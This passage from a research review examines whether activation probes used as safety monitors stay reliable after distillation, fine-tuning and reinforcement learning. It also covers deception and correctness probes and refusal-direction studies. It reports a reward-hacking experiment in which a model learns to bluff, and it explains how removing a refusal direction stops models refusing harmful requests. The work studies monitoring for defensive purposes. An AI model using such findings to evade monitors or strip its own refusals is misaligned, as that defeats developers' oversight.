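The rotation wasn't specific to the safety direction either. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels covered every way of splitting the eight prompt groups into two sets of four. The other three marked whether a prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median. In three of the four families, the safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group-split directions, and in the fourth it rotated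 less than all of them. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation seems to rotate any direction in these models by roughly 30° to 35°.

A simple rule predicts how much accuracy a rotation should cost. Suppose the safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal size, and the old probe points along the old safety direction. The gap between the clouds, measured in standard deviations, is *d′*, which AUC determines:

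*d′* = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If the safety direction has rotated by an angle θ, the old probe picks up only part of the gap that a fresh probe would find:

*d′*(transferred) = *d′*(fresh) · cos θ

For distilled Llama-3.1-8B, the fresh probe's AUC of 0.930 gives a *d′* of 1.414 × 1.476, or 2.09. Multiplying this by the cosine of 35.1°, which is 0.818, gives a predicted *d′* of 1.71 for the transferred probe and a predicted AUC of Φ(1.71/1.414), or about 0.886. Its measured AUC was 0.897.

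The rule's predictions were also too low for the other three distilled models. Applied to their average scores, it predicts AUCs of 0.833 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (measured: 0.875), 0.889 for Qwen2.5-14B (measured: 0.903) and 0.932 for Qwen2.5-32B (measured: 0.942). In round-by-round calculations, the transferred probe kept 88% to 98% of the fresh probe's separation, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. For the chat models, the predictions were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. On Qwen2.5-14B's chat model, the rule predicts that a rotation of only 17.4° would leave 95% of the separation, but the probe kept 88%, so the rule can serve as a reference point but not as a lower limit.

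The safety direction can rotate without making the old probe any worse at separating the classes. Suppose training leaves the gap between the classes unchanged along the old direction and adds a new gap, 70% as large, at right angles to it. The safety direction rotates by 35°, but the old probe separates the classes as well as before. A fresh probe can also use the new gap, so the old one looks worse by comparison. But if the prompts within each class vary a lot along the new direction, the fresh probe gains little from it, and the old one does better relative to the fresh one than the cosine rule predicts. Tsatsos likewise suspects that part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights.

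### How much the wording explains

A probe could transfer well because it detects something easy, such as menacing vocabulary. To check, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher on average, and higher in every test round for every model, so they detected more than vocabulary on these prompts.

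On OR-Bench, the same text classifier scored 0.640. The probes' margin over it shrank to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.06 for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed at 0.20 for Qwen2.5-32B. Part of what the probes still detect after distillation may therefore be how dangerous a request sounds. Training mostly on mathematics and code would probably not remove a model's sensitivity to that.

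With the threshold at a score of zero, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions on the base models, but 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that only sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those OR-Bench prompts. Yet AUC on OR-Bench hardly fell for any model, and it rose by 0.042 for Llama-3.1-8B.

A threshold chosen on one set of prompts can fail on another, even when the model stays the same. Tsatsos also set each base probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

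### When small fine-tunes make a probe stale

Much lighter training than distillation can do more damage to a probe. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and froze them. Some updates then quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Duan counted each combination of model, monitored property, update, layer and training seed as one case, for a total of 2,520.

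Quantization alone lowered the probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% of cases, and in 14% the AUC ended below 0.70, where Duan considers a probe unusable. The median loss was 0.037.

Small fine-tunes hurt probes more than distillation on 800,000 samples did, probably in large part because the probes detected different properties. Duan monitored harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal information, and a refusal property based on XSTest data. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of the personal-information cases but only 8% of the XSTest ones. Excluding quantization, Duan's counts imply about 82% to 86% for personal information and 8% to 12% for XSTest. Tsatsos trained every probe on XSTest, and so tested transfer on the property that was by far the least prone to large drops in Duan's study.

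Several other choices favoured Tsatsos's probes. Tsatsos selected the best layer for each base model, while Duan averaged over six fixed layers, some of them early. Tsatsos averaged activations over eight tokens, while Duan used only the last one. Some of Duan's fine-tunes also trained the model to remove personal information, which would directly change how it handles the text that the most fragile probe classifies. These differences may not fully explain the gap between their results. Shire and Kim fine-tuned a Mistral model with LoRA nine times and found a median AUC loss of about 0.009, a quarter of Duan's figure, but couldn't explain the difference.

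The failures were mostly due to the old probe, not the new model's representation. In 42 cases, Duan retrained probes on the updated activations, and the retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC.

Duan also found a way to repair stale probes without labels. The method runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In one part of the study, it repaired all 111 stale cases by a lenient standard, which required recovering only half the lost AUC. The personal-information probes returned almost exactly to their original AUC of about 0.855.

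In one of Duan's smaller checks, which covered 12 cases, a frozen probe lost 0.082 AUC when applied to the model's response but only 0.030 when applied to the prompt. This difference matters more for reasoning models than for chat models. If the same holds after reasoning training, Tsatsos's results on prompts are too optimistic for a monitor that reads the chain of thought.

### How the alarm rate can fail while AUC holds

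Suppose the scores of benign prompts follow a normal distribution, and a developer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average, which flags 1% of them. An update then raises every score, benign and harmful alike, by 1.3 standard deviations. AUC stays the same, but the threshold is now only 1.03 standard deviations above the benign average and flags 15% of benign prompts.

An upward shift also raises the detection rate. If AUC is 0.917 and harmful scores have the same spread, the old threshold caught 36% of harmful prompts before the update and catches 82% after it. After a downward shift, the monitor raises fewer alarms, which could look like an improvement, but it misses more harmful prompts.

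Shire and Kim measured such changes in 16 public model updates, two of which they tested on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total. For each case, they trained a probe on the earlier model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probe and threshold to the later model. AUC changed by at most 0.0058, and none of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria. But the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in another.

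| Earlier and later model | False-alarm rate, later ÷ earlier | Harmful prompts caught | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 base, its chat version | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B base, Llama-3.1-8B base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Mistral-7B chat v0.1, v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B base, after supervised training | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
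| OLMo 2 7B after supervised training, after preference tuning | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo 2 7B after preference tuning, after RLVR | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu 3 8B after preference tuning, after RLVR | 0.91 | 83% → 81% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the benign prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of those two rates.) The rises in false alarms and detection are both close to those in the normal-score example. The third row shows the opposite failure, with both rates falling. A downward shift of about one standard deviation would produce roughly the falls that Shire and Kim measured.

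The Llama row shows that a high score on the similarity measures from the previous section doesn't guarantee that an old probe will work as well on the new model. The false-alarm rate tripled even though the two models' CKA was at least 0.993 at every layer, which is about as high as CKA gets for different models.

A uniform shift isn't the whole explanation, because updates also stretch or compress the scores. Under a normal distribution, the false-alarm rate depends on both the average μ and the spread σ of the benign scores:

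false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ) / σ)

Here *T* is the fixed threshold. Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the whole set of old benign-prompt scores to match the new average and spread, so they didn't have to assume that real scores are normal. In their second group of updates, this reproduced the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases across several layers. Shifting alone did so in 46.

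What the model was trained on mattered more than how long it was trained. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the Mistral base model with LoRA on either general instructions or safety data. After 25 steps on a safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. More steps didn't increase the false-alarm rate further. At the layer they had chosen for the probe, safety fine-tuning moved the average benign prompt less than twice as far as general fine-tuning did, but the movement along the probe's direction was more than 50 times as large (about 2.1 compared with 0.04).

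If that pattern extends to reasoning models, training for harmlessness should disrupt a harm probe more than a long stage of math training. An older probe would then be harder to reuse on DeepSeek's full R1 than on the distilled models Tsatsos tested, for which DeepSeek documented no safety-specific training.

Setting a higher target false-alarm rate makes the relative increase smaller but doesn't eliminate it. In the normal-distribution example, the same shift of 1.3 standard deviations multiplies a 1% false-alarm rate by 15 but a 5% rate by about 7. With a 5% target, Shire and Kim still found that false alarms at least doubled in five of the 18 cases.

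The false-alarm rate, at least, is easy to correct. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and used the scores to set a new threshold, which returned the rate to within 2% of its target in all nine cases in their first group. For the Mistral base model, the new threshold lowered detection from 79% to 35%, below the 40% from before the update. The apparent rise to 79% had come almost entirely from the probe flagging more prompts of every kind.

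Mapping the new model's activations back to the old model's didn't remove the need to reset the threshold. Shire and Kim tried this kind of map, which Duan recommends, and kept the old threshold. AUC stayed high, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the map and in 13 with the other.

### Which stage of training moves the probe

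None of Shire and Kim's 16 updates turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model. The closest are the last training steps of OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, which apply RLVR to chat models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists RLVR as the final stage for OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the Allen Institute for AI. In both updates, the false-alarm rate changed by less than 10% and AUC by no more than 0.0001.

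Supervised training, an earlier stage in the same OLMo 2 sequence, multiplied the false-alarm rate by almost six. Formatting may explain some of that increase, because Shire and Kim gave the base model raw text and the supervised model prompts in its chat format. When they instead used the activation at the last position of the formatted prompt, the rate changed by no more than a factor of two.

*Fighting the drift*, an anonymous 2026 conference submission, tracked frozen probes through supervised training, preference tuning and reinforcement learning in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. According to Shire and Kim's summary, most of the gap between the frozen probe and a newly trained one, in both AUC and detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, had appeared by the end of the supervised stage. Mapping the new activations back to the old ones closed much of the gap without labels, but it sometimes performed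 worse than the newly trained probe and sometimes worse than the frozen probe unchanged. This is less encouraging than Duan's perfect record on small fine-tunes. Shire and Kim also cite another submission, which found that probes trained on the base model best withstand later training.

Probe directions also change most between the base model and supervised training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained separately at each stage of the Olmo Think models to detect whether the model represents its situation as a test. The probe directions after supervised training, after preference tuning and in the final Think model had cosine similarities of at least 0.998, so they were less than 4° apart. The base model's direction was about 44° from them in the 7B model and 34° in the 32B model.

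Tsatsos had found that some reinforcement-learning checkpoints had almost unchanged activations. On these checkpoints, the base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002 and the safety direction barely rotated. Tsatsos left them out of the main study because they provide little evidence about reinforcement learning that changes a model more.

None of these experiments used a training reward that would change how the model acts on the property the probe detects, so they don't show that reinforcement learning leaves probes intact in general. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) did use such a reward.

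They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles about whether a goal follows from a set of facts and rules. The model could answer "derivable" with a proof, or "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, and a program checked the proof or the list. The reward was deliberately flawed so that answering "derivable" earned a fixed amount even without a valid proof. When the reward for a correct "underivable" was too low compared with this guaranteed amount, the model ended up answering "derivable" to every puzzle.

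Before this training began, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe that distinguished derivable puzzles from underivable ones with 99% accuracy, and they later applied it unchanged to the trained models. In four runs on the easier puzzles, the model became a complete bluffer even though the program was checking its lists. The old probe's AUC in those runs was still 0.92 to 0.98, but at its old threshold its accuracy was only 51% to 64%, when guessing would give about 50%. Fresh probes reached 97.5% in all four runs.

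Training had shifted some scores more than others. In the models that stayed honest, underivable puzzles had average scores between −9 and −18, below the threshold of zero. In the models that ended up bluffing, including others that received the "underivable" reward at random, those averages rose to between +2 and +13. Derivable puzzles still scored higher, at +22 to +27. So in the bluffing models, the old probe classified most underivable puzzles as derivable, just as the models themselves now did.

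Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the bluffing models still represent the truth, and the fresh probes support this conclusion. The AUC makes the old probe look a little better than it is. If the scores were normally distributed, its AUC of 0.92 would mean that the two classes were about 2 standard deviations apart, whereas the AUC of at least 0.99 in the honest runs would mean at least 3.3. The old probe's ranking had therefore also deteriorated, though far less than its accuracy at the old threshold.

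When the reward favoured honest answers, the same kind of training did little to reduce the monitor's accuracy. In the runs on the easier puzzles where the model ended up honest, the old probe and threshold together were still 91% to 99.6% accurate, so reinforcement learning itself didn't cause the failure. The threshold failed where training had taught the model to ignore the distinction the probe was meant to detect, which is also where a developer would most need the monitor. The experiment used one small model and a probe for logical truth, so it doesn't show how often a probe for harm would fail in this way.

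## Training a new probe on each version of the model

Training a new probe on each model avoids relying on an outdated probe, so comparing new probes across related models tests whether reasoning training makes a property easier or harder to detect. Several studies find that properties are easier to detect in reasoning models, with probe accuracy at least ten points higher in one case. But those studies tested the probes on text each model generated, and reasoning models write differently, so the text may account for some of the difference. When the models are given identical prompts, or are probed before they start writing, the differences are usually small.

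### Detecting deceptive arguments

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) trained deception probes on six models. Four were Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two were DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The researchers took exam questions on subjects such as nutrition and business ethics, reduced each to a right and a wrong option, and told each model to write a short, persuasive argument for one of them. An argument for the wrong option counted as deceptive. A logistic-regression probe classified each argument from the activation at its last token.

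On the 1.5B models, the probes did about as well as chance. They reached 70% to 80% on the 7B and 14B chat models and more than 90% on the 7B distilled model. The apparent benefit of reasoning training therefore comes from a single reasoning model. That model wasn't trained from the 7B chat model, so its mathematical pretraining or lack of chat training could also explain the gap.

The test material differed too, because each model wrote its own arguments. Boxo and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini judge the same arguments from the text alone. GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 points more accurate, but its lead narrowed noticeably on arguments from the reasoning models, which suggests those arguments differed in ways a reader could see. If the chain of thought was still in the context, the last token's activation could also reflect a passage where the model worked out the right answer.

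As Boxo and colleagues acknowledge, it is also debatable whether the probes detected deception. The prompt stated that persuasiveness could take priority over accuracy, so a model that argued for a false answer was following instructions.

They also estimated how many directions carry the distinction, using iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a probe, removes the probe's direction from every activation, trains another probe on what is left, and repeats until accuracy falls to chance. Each removal is a subtraction:

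*x′* = *x* − (*x* · *ŵ*) *ŵ*

Here *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. If *x* is (3, 1) and *ŵ* is (0.6, 0.8), then *x* · *ŵ* is 2.6 and *x′* is (1.44, −1.08). Because *x′* has no component along *ŵ*, the old probe can no longer distinguish the examples.

Boxo and colleagues report 20 directions for the 3B chat model and nearly 100 for both the 7B distilled model and the 14B chat model. They give no number for the 7B chat model, so we can't compare the distilled model with a chat model of the same size. The 7B chat model's count might also be close to 100.

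The count depends on how accurately each probe finds its direction, as well as on the model, so a high count doesn't mean that the model represents deception in 100 separate ways. Suppose deception shifts activations along only one direction, and limited data gives each new probe a cosine similarity of just 0.3 with what remains of that shift. Each removal then leaves √(1 − 0.3²), or 95%, of the remaining gap between the two classes. After 15 rounds, about half the original gap would remain.

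### Detecting whether an answer is right

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They split each chain of thought where the model changed course with words such as "wait" or "alternatively", then used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the intermediate answer in each piece and mark it right or wrong. The probe used the last layer's activation at the end of each piece. The researchers also tried small neural networks as probes, but a linear probe was often good enough.

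On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had an AUC of 0.84. Its accuracy was 79% at the end of a piece of the chain of thought and about 65% a tenth of the way through, before the model had written that piece's answer. However, earlier text may already have contained the same answer, because a chain of thought can return to an answer several times.

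The researchers then trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gives a short explanation and one answer. This probe did much worse than the distilled model's probe, even when they tested the distilled model's probe only on final answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of thought improved the model's ability to check itself.

Their experiment doesn't rule out several other explanations. Neither Llama model was trained from the other, and each probe used its own model's output. A long chain of thought may include several checks of the answer, and the activation at the end can reflect the results of those checks. The distilled model's probe also had much more training data. Its 1,000 training problems produced 6,259 labelled pieces, while the chat model produced one example per problem, or at most 1,000.

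Rahman, Gurugubelli and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Origins of Reasoning Performance*, compared reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised training as methods of reasoning training. Linear probes tended to be better at predicting whether an answer was correct when the model was RL-trained. They also replaced the output of individual layers with its average, which did more damage in the deeper layers of RL-trained models but about equal damage across the layers of supervised models. They interpret both results as evidence that RL restructures a model's representations.

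*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project at Stanford, compares the same very small model before and after reinforcement learning. Yeung and Ramaswamy started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that already had supervised training on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. They gave it 100 steps of reinforcement learning with an automatic check and trained new probes on both versions.

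| Where the probe reads | AUC before RL | AUC after RL | Implied gap between classes, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning | 0.904 | 0.980 | 1.8 → 2.9 |
| Expressions of confidence, such as "this works" | 0.887 | 0.852 | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| Random tokens in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.2 → 0.2 |

The values in the last column are based on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The same training made correctness much easier for a probe to detect at the end of the reasoning, and slightly harder at the point where the model expressed its confidence. A study that probed only one of these places would have found a clear effect in one direction.

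Part of the improvement came from differences between puzzles, because a probe can predict correctness fairly well just by recognising easy ones. When Yeung and Ramaswamy calculated AUC separately for each puzzle, the average rose from 0.882 to 0.927, a gain of 0.045 instead of 0.076. Reinforcement learning also raised the share of puzzles the model solved on its first attempt from 28.6% to 53.5%, so its written reasoning had changed as well, and some of the remaining gain may come from that reasoning being clearer.

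### Probing before the model starts to write

Probing a model before it writes anything keeps its own writing out of the comparison. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven models in the Qwen2.5-7B family: the general and mathematical base models, a chat model built from each, two distilled models and one model trained only with RL. The tasks were logic puzzles about who lives in which house, chains of deductions, MATH problems and factual questions. For each task, the probe had to identify the right answer from the model's internal states when the model had read only the problem.

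Their probe was slightly more powerful than a linear one. They added special tokens to mark the item in question, such as a house number and a name, and trained the vectors for these tokens, a small adjustment to the vectors for ordinary tokens, and a linear classifier. To check that the probe wasn't solving the tasks by itself, they applied it to a model with random weights, where it usually did little better than guessing. But on two versions of the deduction task with four options, it scored 55% and 57%, compared with 25% for guessing, so it had evidently learned part of that task by itself.

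The table shows the largest improvement that any later model in each family made over the general base model, in percentage points. The improvement in the model's written answers is in brackets.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B family | Llama-3.1-8B family | Qwen2.5-1.5B family |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, true or false | 10.8 (49.1) | 4.2 (57.4) | 4.5 (29.0) |
| MATH, two options | 12.1 (54.3) | 1.9 (46.3) | 1.9 (42.2) |
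| Hard house puzzles, multiple choice | 3.0 (12.8) | 5.3 (30.1) | 0.0 (4.4) |
| Hard deductions, true or false | 3.6 (20.0) | 0.6 (41.0) | 3.6 (12.2) |
| Factual questions, true or false | 2.4 (10.8) | 1.7 (13.7) | 0.7 (3.8) |

Probe accuracy rose by less than 5 points on 13 of the 16 tasks in the Qwen2.5-7B family, although on four of these the base model's probe already scored 100%. On MATH and the house puzzles, probes trained on some reasoning models did worse than those trained on earlier versions. The two large gains on MATH may be partly due to the mathematical pretraining that several of these models had and the general base model didn't. But the 1.5B family had the same kind of pretraining and improved much less.

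Distilled models consistently had better probe accuracy than the RL-only model. DeepSeek's distilled model and the RL-only model both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so at least that comparison is between models with the same parent. It points the opposite way from Rahman and colleagues' result, but one set of probes identified the right answer to a problem, while the other predicted whether the model's own answer was right. A model could get better at one task without getting better at the other.

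As the models reasoned and the probe received more of the chain of thought, its accuracy rose on MATH and the house puzzles. It rose most in the distilled models, which reached the highest final accuracy. On factual questions, accuracy stayed about the same. On the deductions, where the probe was nearly perfect from the start, accuracy generally fell, and it fell most in the strong reasoning models. A monitor that waits until the end of the reasoning could therefore do worse at detecting a property that is already obvious from the prompt.

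Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested whether the probe's confidence in the right answer predicted whether the model would give that answer, which is close to what Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured. Reasoning models had no consistent advantage. After reasoning, the AUC for true-or-false MATH questions was 0.90 on DeepSeek's distilled model and 0.70 on the Qwen2.5-7B chat model. With two options to choose from, it was 0.85 on the distilled model and 0.95 on the chat model. Across six sets of reasoning tasks, the distilled model had the higher AUC on two, the lower on three and the same on one.

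### Separating the text from the weights

The rise in probe accuracy during reasoning has at least three possible causes. A longer text gives the model more computation before the probe reads its internal states. The text also contains useful steps. And training may have changed the weights so that the model makes better use of the same text.

To separate them, Zhang, Li and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-7B chat model several texts in place of its own chain of thought. Two were chains of thought on the same problem, one written by the general base model and one by DeepSeek's distilled model. Three others were controls: a row of dots as long as the original chain, reasoning of the same length about an unrelated decryption problem, and up to five copies of the question.

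None of the controls improved the probe's accuracy, so extra computation alone was not enough. When the chat model was given another model's chain of thought, probe accuracy was closer to that of the model that wrote the text than to the chat model's usual accuracy. Reasoning text from the full DeepSeek-R1 also raised probe accuracy on the general base model, which had no reasoning training. The researchers conclude that probe accuracy depends mostly on the meaning of the text and little on differences in the weights.

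If a probe does better on a reasoning model's own output, that may be mostly because the output contains better reasoning, which another model's activations would also reflect if it read the same text. This explanation fits the results on correctness and perhaps those on deception.

The experiment doesn't fully measure the effect of the weights. A complete test would give both models both texts, but Zhang, Li and colleagues don't report how the distilled model represents the chat model's reasoning. They also had no classifier that used only the text. A good chain of thought often states the answer, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that statement. They tested problem solving, where the chain of thought adds information that is hard to get from the prompt. A harmful request is usually recognisable from the prompt alone, so the chain of thought may make less difference to a harm probe.

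### Writing out reasoning without new training

Reasoning models differ from chat models in their training and in how much they write. Running the same model with and without a chain of thought isolates the effect of the writing. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* to test how well wrong answers can be detected.

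In the first experiment, models answered multiple-choice questions either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then used the probabilities each model gave to the answer options to separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Model | Questions | AUC, direct answer | AUC, after reasoning | Wrong answers, direct | Wrong answers, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | ARC-Challenge (science) | 0.860 | 0.774 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
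| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU (many subjects) | 0.800 | 0.761 | 19.2% | 8.4% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | ARC-Challenge | 0.782 | 0.702 | 32.6% | 12.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MMLU | 0.718 | 0.642 | 45.4% | 22.6% |

Without any change to the weights, reasoning made both models more accurate and their remaining errors harder to detect. After a chain of thought, the models gave wrong answers nearly as high a probability as right ones. This makes sense if the final answer mostly repeats the conclusion the model has just written. In further experiments with open-ended questions, detectors that compare several answers to the same question held up better than those based on internal states or the model's own assessment.

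Part of the decline could be a selection effect, because reasoning may have corrected the errors that were easy to detect. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions, so the chat model's errors fell from about 111 to 27.

Cheng, Su and colleagues also left out detectors that need their own training, so their results don't show that a fitted probe would get worse. In their two Llama models, answer probabilities separated right from wrong answers better in the chat model than in the distilled one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared the same two models and found that a fitted probe did so better in the distilled model. The two studies used different question sets, but distillation may have made the correctness signal stronger in the activations and weaker in the final probabilities.

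### What a fair comparison has to control

A probe can score almost perfectly because of how its test was designed. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to distinguish three kinds of reasoning: deduction, generalising from examples, and finding the best explanation. The probe was 100% accurate, but each kind of reasoning came from a different benchmark, and one benchmark offered two answer options while the others offered four. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the benchmark's identity, the number of options and the response length, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about the same as guessing.

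That drop was almost guaranteed. Every question from a given benchmark had the same label, so removing the benchmark's identity also removed the average difference between the labels. That would have brought a linear probe close to chance even if the model represented the three kinds of reasoning separately. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed some real signal. Their result does show that the original 100% score was not evidence about reasoning, because the probe could have reached it by recognising the benchmark. Removing only the number of options and the length would be a fairer test, which they leave for later work.

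The same problem can affect a comparison between model versions. If a chat model's harmful examples come from one dataset and its harmless ones from another, a new probe may learn to tell the datasets apart. Reasoning training could then raise the probe's score by making the model more sensitive to formatting differences between the datasets. Taking both kinds of example from the same source, as Boxo and colleagues did with their pairs of arguments, makes this less likely.

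Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the text shows how much the activations add. The post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small Qwen model that learned to exploit a loophole in the program that graded its mathematics. A probe detected the exploit almost perfectly, but a simple text search could also find it, because the model was copying a value from the prompt.

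Response length can be a strong baseline for predicting whether a solution is correct. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, measured how much activations change from one token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that transform them most. This measure separated right from wrong solutions better in reasoning models than in other models, but the number of tokens in the response was a competitive predictor. The measure still worked among Qwen3-4B responses of similar length, so it captured more than length. Because the reasoning models and the others mostly came from different families, the effect of reasoning training itself is uncertain.

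The comparison also needs to control for problem difficulty. If a stronger model fails only on the hardest problems, a probe can predict its failures by recognising those problems. Calculating AUC within each problem, as Yeung and Ramaswamy did, avoids this, but it requires several attempts at each problem and excludes problems where the attempts are all right or all wrong.

The type of probe and the layer can also change the result. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), linear probes did little better than chance at predicting a reasoning model's final answer from points within its chain of thought. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, succeeded. In *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning*, ordinary probes for logical structure became much less accurate at the last layer of a DeepSeek-R1 model but not of a Qwen2.5 chat model. Someone who compared only the last layers would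 be likely to conclude that the reasoning model had lost this information, though it was still easy to read in earlier layers.

The most direct control is to run the same text through both models. For a monitor that reads the chain of thought, this means testing each model on its own reasoning and on the other's. For a monitor that reads prompts, identical prompts are enough. On Tsatsos's prompts, harm probes newly trained on each model scored slightly higher on the distilled models than on their base models, but in three of the four families they scored lower on the distilled models than on the chat models.

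## Whether refusal and harm signals become concentrated or scattered

A refusal signal can be concentrated in a few directions in activation space, at a few token positions, or in a few of the model's components. It can be concentrated in one of these ways and scattered in another, as when hundreds of components each add a little along the same direction. In reasoning models, refusal seems to involve more than one direction. Whether the model will refuse is usually settled early, sometimes in the first sentence of the chain of thought, but in some poorly aligned models the refusal signal drops just before the response. A small share of the components accounts for much of that drop. Few of the experiments behind these findings compare a reasoning model with the model it was trained from, so they rarely isolate the effect of reasoning training.

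### How many directions

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found evidence that refusal in ordinary chat models depends on a single direction in the models' activations. They studied 13 models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, at many layers and token positions, and kept the most effective of the resulting directions. Removing that direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. Other abilities barely changed.

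A model may have more than one direction that can switch refusal on and off. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two later results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness, at the instruction, and a separate one for refusal, at the tokens just after the instruction. A jailbroken model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) computes a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals, including refusals for safety and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, but steering with any of them had much the same effect on behaviour.

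The difference between harmfulness and refusal matters for monitoring because a probe for refusal will tend to score lowest on the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch.

Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the removal experiment on four reasoning models: DeepSeek's distilled Llama 8B and Qwen 7B, Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A judge model scored each response from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. On 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse, removing a refusal direction raised the average score to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the tokens used to find the direction. They conclude that the method is less reliable on reasoning models than on chat models.

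Removing the direction also did more damage to other abilities. Performance on benign reasoning tests fell in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and test, typically by 5% to 30% in relative terms. With one version of the direction removed, GPT-OSS-20B failed to finish about 40% of its chains of thought.

A single direction still has a lot of influence on refusal in these models. On a wider set of 487 prompts, removing it lowered refusal rates from 30–93% to about 10% or less in every model.

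Part of the difference from chat models may come from how the studies were done. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used only harmful or borderline prompts and compared those the model refused with those it answered. These two procedures can find different directions. The studies also used different benchmarks. In addition, a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error in a long chain of thought. A stronger test would apply the same procedure to a reasoning model and the model it was trained from.

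Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed the refusal direction twice, once from the tokens at the end of the prompt and once from the chain of thought. The two directions generally had low cosine similarity. In the distilled Llama model, removing the chain-of-thought direction raised the average score to 0.89, compared with only 0.29 for the end-of-prompt direction. In the other three models, removing the end-of-prompt direction had a slightly larger effect.

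A developer who wants to monitor both the prompt and the reasoning should therefore fit a separate probe for each. Here the safety direction changes within one model as it goes from processing the prompt to generating the reasoning, which is a different problem from the direction's rotation between a base model and its distilled version.

### When the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether the chain of thought affects the outcome by sampling five chains for each prompt and five responses to each chain. They used 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts, plus 500 more borderline ones for this test.

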